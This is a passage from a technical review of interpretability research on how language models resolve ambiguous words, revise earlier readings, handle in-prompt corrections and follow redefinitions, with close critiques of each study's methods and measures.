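The sentences for measuring distance were chosen less carefully. The sets for all three models pair "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs", and "They have a cast for acting" with "They have a cast for healing". Each pair is identical up to and including the ambiguous word, so the distances must be zero. These pairs also passed a check that the two sentences lead to different next-token predictions. The predictions can't differ at "pen" or "cast", so the check presumably used a later position.

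Two pairs out of more than 150 would barely change a median. A subtler problem affects pairs in which the clue follows the word, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The vectors at "bank" are not influenced by "of the river" or "to deposit money", because those words come later. The distance between the vectors comes from the earlier words, "The" and "I need to go to the", which are only weak evidence about the sense.

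As a control, Scott and colleagues compared matching words in reordered sentences in Llama, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.19 in late layers, far below those for homonyms. This rules out word order as the main cause of the separation. But the reordered sentences contain nearly the same words, while the homonym sentences usually have different topics, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of sense.

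The control distances also rise and fall. They shrink by about 15 per cent from the middle to the late layers, compared with 12 per cent for the homonyms. So in Llama, the late shrinkage isn't specific to ambiguous words, and the model may simply be adapting all its word vectors to predict the next token.

### Comparing uses of the same sense

A better control is the same word used twice in the same sense. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, built this into their measure. They collected ten sentences for each of a homonym's two senses and converted the cosines between the word's vectors into angles. After correcting for how similar random words are at each layer, they computed a disambiguation score in degrees:

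D-score = similarity within a sense − similarity across senses

General differences in wording affect both terms and mostly cancel, so a positive score is good evidence that the vectors reflect sense.

The layer with the best score depended on the model family. For English homonyms, the three Llama 3 models peaked at 19 to 25 per cent of their depth, with scores of 15 to 17 degrees, and the Qwen2.5 models peaked at 29 to 39 per cent. Scores in both families then declined. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found a similar early peak in Llama 2, around layers 6 to 8 of 32. The GPT-2 models peaked much later, at 71 to 100 per cent of their depth, and the two largest peaked in the last layer.

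The rise and fall that Scott and colleagues observed still appears in Llama and Qwen under the better control, but it isn't a general rule. The pattern varies even within a single model. Llama 3.2 3B separated English homonyms best at layer 6 and Chinese ones at layer 23.

DeBERTa-v3-large, a bidirectional model with only 434 million parameters, had the highest score, 25 degrees. Its ability to use clues that follow the word probably explains part of its advantage.

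Ma and colleagues also found that models almost always separated the senses better when they belonged to different parts of speech, as with the insect "fly" and the verb "fly". Grammar may therefore account for some of the separation in other studies. Scott and colleagues' patching pairs include "The metal can holds tomato soup" and "Yes I can help you now". A model could predict different next words here just by recognising that the first "can" is a noun and the second is an auxiliary verb.

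### Why predictions can diverge as vectors converge

The growing divergence between predictions may not mean that the senses are becoming more distinct, because KL divergence can depend heavily on the vectors' length, which cosine distance ignores. Suppose one vector gives two candidate tokens the scores 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.46. If both vectors become ten times as long, the angle between them stays the same, but the scores become 10 and 0 for one and 0 and 10 for the other, and the divergence rises to about 10.

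Some of the increase in divergence could come from vectors growing longer with depth, if Scott and colleagues didn't rescale them. Models normally rescale the final vector before computing scores, which limits this effect, but Scott and colleagues describe only multiplying each layer's vector by the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, where it may return the input token for both sentences and make their predictions look alike.

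The patching experiment avoids these problems because it uses the model's actual output, but its most striking figure was nearly guaranteed. The model predicts the next token from a word's last-layer vector, so copying that vector into another run also copies the prediction, whether or not the word is ambiguous. The results suggest that Scott and colleagues read the prediction at the position they patched. If they had read it at the end of the sentence, late patches at "bank" would have had little effect, because later positions would have had few layers left in which to attend to the word.

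The researchers kept only patching pairs whose ten most likely tokens overlapped by less than 40 per cent before patching. The match of about 95 per cent in late layers therefore confirms that the two vectors lead to different predictions, which the choice of sentences had already ensured. The 23 to 34 per cent match after early patches may just be the original overlap.

Patching the word's vector in the middle layers made 66 to 79 per cent of the most likely tokens match the source sentence, even though the remaining layers could still attend to the earlier words of the sentence it was patched into. By that depth, the word's own vector already holds much of the contextual information that shapes the prediction.

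Scott and colleagues also zeroed the residual stream at one layer at a time and measured how much of the separation survived. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing early layers removed nearly all the difference between the two sentences, both in the vectors and in the predictions, while zeroing late layers had much less effect. In Llama, the vectors lost at most about 14 per cent of their separation, but the predictions lost 95 per cent or more of theirs whichever layer was zeroed. Llama and Qwen share most of their design, and the researchers found no architectural explanation for the difference. Zeroing the stream also deletes everything earlier layers have written, so these figures are weak evidence of what any one layer contributes to choosing a sense.

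### Features for separate senses

If each sense has its own direction, a sparse autoencoder might find those directions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small (*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, 2025), using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the autoencoder's most active feature at the word was the same in both sentences.

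In a sentence about astronauts, the strongest feature for "space" favoured tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In a sentence about a gap between someone's teeth, it favoured "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". Across the dataset, when a word had different senses in two contexts, its strongest feature became more likely to differ between them starting around layer 6 of 12.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that, of the parts of layer 4, the attention output had the highest share. They interpret this as a sign that attention helps to distinguish senses, which would fit Rivière and Trott's findings. However, an autoencoder whose features activate at random gets the best possible result on this measure, because its strongest feature hardly ever repeats. The attention output did worse than the other parts on a measure that also requires same-sense pairs to share a feature. Its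 features may partly be responding to differences between any two sentences.

We would expect the strongest feature to change if context removed the other sense, but also if context only outweighed it, because the outer-space feature could then still be active in second place. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of looking only at the strongest feature and suggest comparing the whole set of active features. In their example, "shuttle" is still among the seven highest-scoring tokens for the sentence about teeth. This could be a remnant of the outer-space sense, but it comes from a single feature of a single word.

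In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) created ambiguous words so they knew which meanings each one combined. They merged pairs of words in recipes or children's stories, then trained six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered text. "Marmalade" and "structure" became the homonym "structalade", while "mango" and "papaya" became the more general word "papango". Inside the models, context resolved words like "structalade" to one of their meanings, but words like "papango" stayed general.

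So models don't narrow down every word that could mean two things. One possible reason is that the text around "papango" rarely contains anything true of mangoes but false of papayas, so attention has little information to add that would favor one meaning. Selection would then be a side effect of adding relevant context, with no separate step for finding and deleting rival meanings. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

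### Senses as a weighted mixture

Some language models build the idea of outweighing into their design. In a Backpack model, every token has several sense vectors v_k, and the context determines how much weight α_k each receives:

h = Σ α_k v_k, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one

Here the model selects a sense by increasing the weight on its vector, which necessarily reduces the weights on the other sense vectors. Those vectors remain available, but one with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to h.

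In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert an ordinary decoder, SmolLM2 360M, into this form. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. When they instead added a mixture of sense vectors to the model's existing final vector, perplexity stayed at 25. They attribute the failed conversions to insufficient capacity. The 32 most important directions in the model's final vectors covered only 85 per cent of the variance, and covering 95 per cent took 287 directions.

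An ordinary model's final vectors therefore aren't just weighted mixtures of a few dozen senses. But a final vector has to contain everything relevant to the next token, including grammar and topic, so the failed conversion is weak evidence about how a middle layer combines the two senses of "mouse". The mixture that worked came from an extra network that Cruz and Aji trained for the purpose, so it shows that sense information can be extracted from an ordinary model, but not that the model itself represents senses that way.

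### Removed or outweighed?

The distance between a word's vectors in two sentences can't show whether context has removed the unwanted sense. In a toy example, "mouse" starts at (3, 3), where the first number measures "animal" and the second measures "device". If context adds 12 to whichever sense fits, the word becomes (15, 3) in a sentence about the animal and (3, 15) in one about the device. The cosine distance between these vectors is about 0.62, although each still contains all of the unwanted sense.

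If context removes the unwanted sense, and both vectors have a third entry of 2.3 for something they share, the vectors become (3, 0, 2.3) and (0, 3, 2.3), and the cosine distance between them is about 0.63. The median distance in Qwen's middle layers was also 0.63, so that result is possible whether or not context removes the unwanted sense. Patching the whole vector doesn't settle the question, because it carries over the favoured sense together with anything left of the other one.

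When the clue comes after the word, as in "I need a pen for pigs", it can't remove anything from the word's own vectors, so the model has to infer at later positions that the pen is an enclosure.

When the clue comes first, outweighing is still the simpler explanation, because it only requires attention to add information from "wireless" to "mouse". Removal would also require some component to cancel the animal sense, and much of the cancellation researchers have found between layers seems to occur in any text. The evidence therefore favours outweighing, perhaps with some weakening of the other sense, and none of these experiments shows complete removal.

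Probes could test more directly whether context removes a word's other sense or only outweighs it, but Scott and colleagues leave them to future work. A researcher could apply an "animal" probe to "mouse" after "wireless" and after a neutral word. If the animal component were equally large in both cases, context would only have outweighed it. If it were smaller after "wireless", context would have removed at least part of it.

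## Can a meaning be corrected once it has formed?

When the clue to a word's meaning comes after the word, a decoder cannot use it to change the word's own vectors. The clue can only affect how later positions use those vectors. Even when the clue comes before the word, the right sense may form in too late a layer for later positions to use it.

### A clue that comes after the word

In the text "I see a bank. I am holding a fishing rod. Is it a geographical feature?", the model has only "I see a" as context when it reaches "bank". The word's vectors will mix the financial and river senses, probably with more weight on the financial one.

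The vectors at "bank" would be the same if the next sentence were "I am holding a cheque". But attention heads at "rod" can attend to "bank", and heads in the question can attend to both words, so the model may still answer "yes". In that case, the river meaning is represented at "rod" or in the question, and the vectors at "bank" remain unchanged.

A later clue therefore can't replace or add to the meaning at the earlier word. If the text mentions the bank again, the new occurrence can use information from the fishing rod from the first layer on, but the first occurrence's vectors remain unchanged and available to later words.

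Models with attention in both directions don't have this limit. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) recomputed the vectors of RoBERTa, one such model, after each added word. Even the vector of a sentence's first word shifted in ways that helped distinguish misleading sentences from clear ones.

### Sentences that force a second reading

The misleading sentences were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to one interpretation and then rule it out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first think the man hunted the deer. Then "ran" shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. The word "deer" has the same meaning in both interpretations and only its grammatical role changes, but the limit on revising earlier vectors is the same as when a word's meaning changes.

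Models seem to represent both readings before they reach the decisive word. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that affect how a small model, Pythia 70M, continues openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". Features for both readings were active at once. They reversed the model's preference by turning subject features on, turning object features off, and changing features that mark the end of a clause. Changing random features had no such effect.

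Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied what happens to the object reading after "ran" has ruled it out. The study covered 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Ding followed each garden-path sentence with the start of another sentence and measured how strongly the model favoured an object there:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

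A missing comma in the first sentence could raise L simply by making missing commas more likely. Ding therefore also used versions with a comma and versions with a verb such as "slept", which can't take an object. The lasting effect of the abandoned reading is then

A = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept", without commas) − (the same difference, with commas)

On the main set of sentences, A was positive in all 22 models tested and averaged 0.72. An effect of that size roughly doubles the odds that the model treats "the baby" as an object. It was 76 per cent of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

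To find where the effect comes from, Ding used activation patching on nine models. The patch replaced the vectors at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the comma already suggests that the deer is a subject. On average, 37 per cent of the effect remained, and in the two largest models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, about 1 per cent. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. So the abandoned analysis affected how the model processed later text through vectors computed before the correction.

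The correction also affects later predictions. When the decisive word was more surprising, most models assigned a lower probability to an object in a later garden-path sentence. This effect came mainly from the vectors of the main clause. The old and new analyses are therefore stored at different positions, and a model can use either when it processes later text.

Comprehension questions are a less reliable guide to what persists. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "yes" as wrong. People averaged 37 per cent correct, and the best model of the time, o1-preview, reached 78 per cent. But models also did worse when the deer was a plausible thing to hunt in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which creates no initial misreading to correct.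 Many of the errors may therefore be guesses about what probably happened.

Two other results support this caution. Ding found that sentences that led to more wrong answers didn't have a stronger effect on later text. Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma 2 2B answered questions about a sentence using almost none of the features that had determined its reading of that sentence, and changing those features made little difference to its answers. But their method captured only part of each mechanism, so it could have missed some reuse of those features.

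### When the text corrects itself

An explicit correction also leaves the earlier statement with some influence. Ding tested texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence still included "Thursday" but was about a dinner. In eight of nine models, the earlier statement about the meeting raised the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by a factor of about 2 to 10 compared with the control. Ding describes these models as still preferring the old value, but the measure doesn't show that, because "Monday" can remain the more likely answer even when the odds of "Thursday" rise.

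In six of the nine models, stopping the answer from attending to the old statement didn't reduce that statement's influence, but stopping all later positions from attending to it did. Other positions, including those in the correction, had already picked up the old value and passed it on.

Old values become a bigger problem as they accumulate. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models repeated updates to the same variable and asked for its current value. In a simple version of the task, 331 of Qwen2.5 7B's 333 errors were earlier values of the right variable. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without updates.

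The current value was usually still readable when the model gave an old one. In a related test with dialogues about people's preferences, a probe on the final-layer vector at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. With shuffled labels, the figures were 3 to 6 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention that favours the old values. If the current value and k old ones all get the same attention score, the current value receives 1/(k + 1) of their combined attention, so its share shrinks with each update.

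They then raised the attention scores of the current value's positions and lowered those of the old ones. Accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 42 to 89 per cent, and every answer that had been right stayed right. The method relies on a program that can already identify the current value, so it isn't a general solution. But it shows that a model can use a correction without any change to the old value's vectors.

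### Repeating the text

Supplying the text twice also gets around the limit of word order. In "I see a bank. I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank. I am holding a fishing rod", the second "bank" can attend to the first "fishing rod".

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether a model uses this. They gave Mistral 7B sets of three sentences with the same opening. Two of the endings were similar in meaning and the third was different. When each sentence appears only once, the vectors of the opening have to be identical in all three. When the researchers repeated each sentence and averaged the vectors of the opening in the second copy, the averages were typically closer together for the two sentences with similar endings, so the vectors of early words had come to reflect what follows them.

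Repetition also improves answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repeating the whole prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. Padding the prompts to the same length with full stops didn't help. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. This fits the explanation, because in a single copy the model processes those options before it reaches the question.

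*Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports no such gain from repeating only the question. This is unsurprising if the gain comes from processing the passage that the question is about a second time, because that passage still appears only once.

### When the right sense comes too late

Putting the clue first solves the problem of word order, but depth still limits when later positions can use the meaning. At layer 10, a later position can read only what the vector at "bank" contained when it entered layer 10. If the river sense becomes clear at layer 25, later positions can't use it until layer 26. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) uses the same word to illustrate how a model can settle on "river bank" deep in the network, where the shallower layers of later tokens can't access the result.

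Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, proposed that this causes some of the errors models make about context. They call it the race-condition hypothesis, after the programming error in which two processes run side by side and the result depends on which finishes first. In the model, one process uses the clue to settle the meaning of "bank", while another uses "bank" to answer the question. If the second process uses the word before the first has finished, the model is more likely to answer wrongly.

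The researchers tested this mainly on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Each prompt contained a clue, a yes/no question and zero to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia as distractors. Every question had a partner with the opposite answer, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as they added distractors. For the internal experiments, they chose the number of distractors and the position of the clue that brought accuracy closest to 50 per cent.

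| Dataset | Example of a clue | Paired questions | Question pairs | Accuracy in the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ambiguous words | I am holding a fishing rod. | Is it a geographical feature? / a financial institution? | 120 | 50% (three distractors) |
| Renamed capitals | The capital city of Egypt was just renamed from Cairo to Beirut. | Is the capital city of Egypt named Beirut? / Cairo? | 741 | 49% (one distractor) |
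| 40 professions | The soldier is somebody's grandmother. | Is the soldier a woman? / a man? | 240 | 85% (one distractor) |

In the first dataset, a sentence such as "I see a bank" follows the clue. In the other two, the question repeats the country or profession after the clue. The model can therefore use the clue to interpret the later occurrence in all three datasets. The professions dataset produced far fewer errors than the others, so it is the weakest test of what causes them.

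The first prediction is that the question's tokens draw information from the word only in a limited range of layers. In all three datasets, their attention to the word was highest in the middle layers. Lepori and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". At around layer 20, the size of the gap between the two scores began to differ between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. The answer itself couldn't yet be read from the scores there, because "no" scored higher in the first half of the model and "yes" in much of the second half, whatever the right answer was.

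They also blocked attention to certain sentences, five layers at a time. Hiding the clue lowered accuracy and hiding the distractors raised it, but only in roughly the first half of the model. This is good evidence that context stops affecting the answer at about that depth. It doesn't show that the clue works by changing the vector at "bank", because the block also kept the question from attending directly to the hidden sentences.

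### Moving a late vector to an earlier layer

The second prediction is that the model fails because the word's own vector doesn't hold the correct sense in time. Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes to have the model describe what the vector meant at every second layer. In one text about a water source, the model described "spring" as a software framework at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and water flowing from the ground at layer 8. Distractors made the correct sense appear at a later layer.

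They then patched the word's vector in three ways. In cross-patching, they took the vector from a run without distractors and put it into the same layer of a run with distractors. In backpatching, they took it from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer of the same prompt. In frozen backpatching, they did the same but held the vector constant up to the layer it came from, so that it received no extra processing.

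All three interventions raised accuracy on all three datasets. Backpatching added more than 30 percentage points for ambiguous words. Frozen backpatching gave similar gains, which suggests that the benefit comes from making the right sense available earlier, not from processing it for longer. The main interventions also gave similar results in Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma is smaller, with 26 layers, and its reading period ended near layer 10, so this period may take up a fairly constant share of a model's depth.

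The size of the gain is less certain, because Lepori and colleagues searched over layers for each question pair and counted the pair as solved if any choice worked. No single choice of layers came close to the 30-point gain, and moving late vectors into the earliest layers often made answers worse. To control for the search, they added random noise to the word's vector in about 200 runs per question pair, which helped only slightly. But the noise changed each entry by only about 1 or 5 per cent, probably a much smaller change than substituting a vector from another layer.

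### Is it a race?

Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that some failures occur because the model never settles on the correct sense, rather than settling on it too late. When the model answered wrongly, the correct sense was less likely to appear in the word's vector at any layer than when it answered correctly.

The success of backpatching has another possible explanation. Biran and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for questions that need two facts in sequence, and it corrected up to 66 per cent of failures, according to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026). They took this to mean that models often find the first fact too late to look up the second. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that early layers recall relevant knowledge too weakly, and that a vector from a deeper layer strengthens the recall. Both explanations predict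 that backpatching helps, so its success doesn't show which is right. The delay caused by distractors is more specific evidence for a race.

The reading period also does not always end halfway through the model. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the difference in attention to old values between right and wrong answers was largest in Qwen's late layers. But their models had to copy a value into the answer, whereas Gemma had to answer a yes/no question about a word. A model may well read a word's sense in the middle layers and fetch a word to copy much later.

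The race-condition hypothesis plausibly explains some errors, and the evidence for it is strongest for ambiguous words and renamed capitals. It also implies that a word's vector can contain the right meaning in the model's last layers without that meaning affecting the answer.

Lepori and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to develop their patches into a practical method, which would need a way to choose the word to patch and the layers to use. The other is to build models with recurrent connections, so that results from deep layers at one token can reach the early layers of the next.

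Researchers have since tried versions of the second idea. *Back Attention* (2025) lets a lower layer attend to vectors from higher layers. On an addition task, this raised a one-layer transformer's accuracy from 83.8 to 93.8 per cent, slightly above the 92.5 per cent of an ordinary two-layer transformer. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) combines each token's embedding with the previous token's top-layer vector. On two memory tasks, this raised the accuracy of a probe at the bottom of the model from near chance to at least 99.6 per cent. The information therefore reaches the bottom layer, but the probe doesn't measure how well the model uses it there. Neither experiment tested ambiguous words.

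### Writing the meaning out

An ordinary decoder can get a similar loop by reasoning in writing. Suppose it writes "He is fishing, so this is a river bank" before it answers. The new "bank" comes after all the clues, so the model can use them to interpret it. The model's deepest layers also produce the word "river", which then enters the first layer as a new token. Its embedding already points to the right sense, so the answer no longer depends on how many layers the model needed to resolve the original "bank".

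*Layer-Order Inversion* argues that accounts based on layer order cannot easily explain why written steps help. This objection seems too strong, because writing out a step feeds a result from the late layers back in at the first layer, much as backpatching moves a vector to an earlier layer.

Lepori and colleagues began their prompts for ambiguous words and professions with "Please answer succinctly", which largely prevented models from reasoning before they answered, so the error rates describe immediate answers. Models that reason at length first, as many now do, could avoid some of these errors. The repetition experiments are consistent with this. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt produced only 5 significant gains in 28 comparisons, with one loss. They note that the reasoning often begins by restating the prompt.

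But written reasoning doesn't guarantee a correction. If the model writes down the wrong sense, that becomes input to later steps too. The original vectors also remain in the context. Amouyal and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning made no significant difference to answers about garden-path sentences.

When a value is updated repeatedly, how much reasoning helps depends on the model and the task. After 256 old values, GPT-4o reasoned briefly but gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then used warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, in which each step depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Tracking such a log is far harder than settling what "bank" means,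 so these failures are weak evidence of how often reasoning would fail on a single ambiguous word.

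## Do models obey when told that a word means something else?

A prompt can state a word's new meaning, as in "Redefine π as 462", or it can use the word in the new way and leave the model to infer the meaning. In both cases, the simplest test is whether the model's answers follow the new meaning. Two early tests from 2023 gave results that seemed to conflict. In one, larger models were worse at following a stated redefinition, while in the other they were better at following examples.

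### Early tests of large and small models

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions about symbols and words with altered meanings. For example, after the prompt redefines π as 462, the model has to give "4" a higher probability than "3" as the first digit of π. People who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answer every time.

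In every series of models, the largest model did worse than the smallest, although the trend in between was noisy. The smallest models all beat chance, but more than half of the largest models did no better than chance.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and therefore less on the prompt. That may be right, but the small models' success is weak evidence that they applied the redefinition. A small model could favour "4" simply because "462" appeared earlier in the prompt, without connecting the number to π. Most of the models had also been trained only to continue text, not to treat the first sentence as an instruction.

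Models had a similar problem with code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes prompts that swap two of Python's built-in functions, `len` (which measures length) and `print`. After the swap, the correct way to print the length of x is `len(print(x))`, but models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`. This task also showed inverse scaling.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples instead of a stated rule. A normal prompt for classifying film reviews pairs each example review with the label "positive" or "negative". The researchers flipped these labels, then asked the model to label a new review. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the flip perfectly would score close to zero, and one that ignored it would score as well as it did with normal examples.

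Flipped examples had little effect on small models' answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct examples to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones, averaged over six tasks. Roughly three quarters of its answers matched the flipped examples. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the flipped examples weakened their usual answers without reversing them.

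Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to follow flipped labels. Accuracy against the usual labels fell as low as 31 per cent in Google's PaLM models, but it never fell below chance in Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version. Yet Flan-PaLM was better at learning from examples that used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", beating ordinary PaLM by 9.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning seems to have helped the models learn new pairings, while also making them stick more closely to the usual meanings of labels.

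Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict between the two results about size. Redefine gave a model one sentence of evidence for the new meaning, while Wei and colleagues gave it 32 examples. The tasks also differ, since calculating with a new value of π means using a redefined symbol in the question, whereas following flipped labels only requires choosing the other label at the end.

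### An override rate that is always zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using eight classification tasks and up to eight examples per prompt. The main result was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override the learned meanings of label words in models of this size.

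The result follows from how the paper calculates the rate:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG, so no answer can match both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the examples move every label one step around a cycle. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the flip every time or ignored it. The abstract defines the rate differently, as "correctness under flipped semantics", which would be a useful measure but isn't the one that came out at zero.

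The last column of the table shows how often answers matched the flipped label, which is the informative figure. The tests use film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, with eight examples in each prompt. Krishna Kumar reports 52.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the other models, the figure is 100 minus the accuracy, because the analysis leaves out answers that match neither label.

| Model | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Answers following the flip |
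|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct split its answers evenly between the two meanings. Guessing could produce the same split, so its score doesn't show that it had learned the new rule. The base version gives better evidence, because it followed the flip in almost two thirds of its answers.

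Eight examples may also have been too few to show what these models can do. The instruct model's accuracy was 86.6 per cent with one flipped example, 76.4 with two, 68.6 with four and 47.4 with eight. It was still falling when the experiment stopped.

The prompts created a second conflict by opening with an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG, which is a request for the ordinary labels. A model that gave the true label was following this instruction, and the prompts included no instruction to give the examples priority.

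The tasks with more than two labels partly support a narrower version of Krishna Kumar's conclusion. On news articles with four possible topics, 43.9 per cent of the instruct model's answers matched the true label, 20.8 per cent matched the shifted one, and the remaining 35 per cent matched neither. Random guessing would have matched the shifted label about 25 per cent of the time. So the examples disrupted the model's usual answers without teaching it the new rule.

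### Replacing the words in the input

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) changed the words a model reads rather than flipping the labels it has to produce. It replaced many of the words in a task with unrelated words of similar frequency, so that "love" might become "today" throughout the prompt. A model that worked out the substitutions from the examples could recover the original text.

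Some words were unchanged, and a model could get many answers right from those alone. The researchers therefore used a random cipher as a control, which picks a new replacement each time a word appears and so leaves no rule to learn. They measured learning as the difference in accuracy between the two ciphers.

With 20 examples, accuracy was higher under the consistent cipher than under the other cipher in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3 per cent under the consistent cipher and 64.7 per cent under the other, and the gap reached 10 points with 50 examples. The largest gap with 20 examples was 9.5 points, for Qwen2.5 7B on a sentence-completion task. On a task about what pronouns refer to, the gaps were below 2 points and mostly not significant. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B model under both ciphers, but the gap between ciphers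 was no larger.

These gains show that the models used the cipher's consistency, but the models may not have assigned new meanings to the words. If "today" always stands in for "love", a model could learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without connecting the word with love. This shortcut wouldn't help much with sentence completion, where the right answer isn't tied to a fixed label. But a consistent cipher also preserves repetition. If a text mentions a school twice, the same replacement word appears twice, which could help a model follow the text without decoding it.

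### New values for constants and units

Later work on stated redefinitions has included larger and newer models. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on altered constants and units. Some prompts assigned a new value, such as −10 for π or 100 seconds for a minute. Others redefined one constant as another, such as π as Planck's constant. The questions had three levels of difficulty, illustrated by "What is the first digit of π?", "What is π multiplied by 3?" and "What is the Earth's surface area?"

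The researchers called an answer anchored if it would have been right before the redefinition. The table shows how often six of the models gave anchored answers to questions about constants when they answered in their own words. The assignments are the hardest kind, mostly negative or absurdly large values, and the swaps are between constants of very different sizes. Each figure comes from 15 questions, so one answer changes it by almost 7 percentage points.

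| Model | Assigned value, first digit | Assigned value, multi-step | Swapped constant, first digit | Swapped constant, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 13% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3 405B | 0% | 27% | 27% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 27% | 33% | 27% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 33% | 53% | 67% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 13% | 33% | 40% |

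When the prompt assigned a constant a new value and asked for its first digit, the largest Llama model and Claude never gave the old answer. Models had more trouble when the prompt swapped two constants, perhaps because the second constant's name also has its usual associations. Some models stuck to the old value more often when the questions were multiple-choice. On multi-step questions about swapped constants, Llama 3 405B chose the old answer in 14 of 15 cases.

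The multi-step questions are a poor test of Stringli and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less flexible. Most of them never mention the redefined constant; the question about the Earth, for example, doesn't contain π. If the prompt only changes what the symbol stands for, the ordinary answer is right, because calling 500 "π" doesn't change the size of the Earth. The ordinary answer is wrong only if the prompt describes a world with different geometry. A capable model might reasonably answer according to the first reading.

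Small models also had fewer opportunities to anchor. Without any redefinition, Llama 3 8B answered 53 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the 405B model. A model that can't work out the ordinary answer is unlikely to give it after a redefinition. The 8B model also often refused to accept the new value, and these refusals made up 56 per cent of its completely wrong answers in the basic free-form test, compared with about 1 per cent of the 405B model's.

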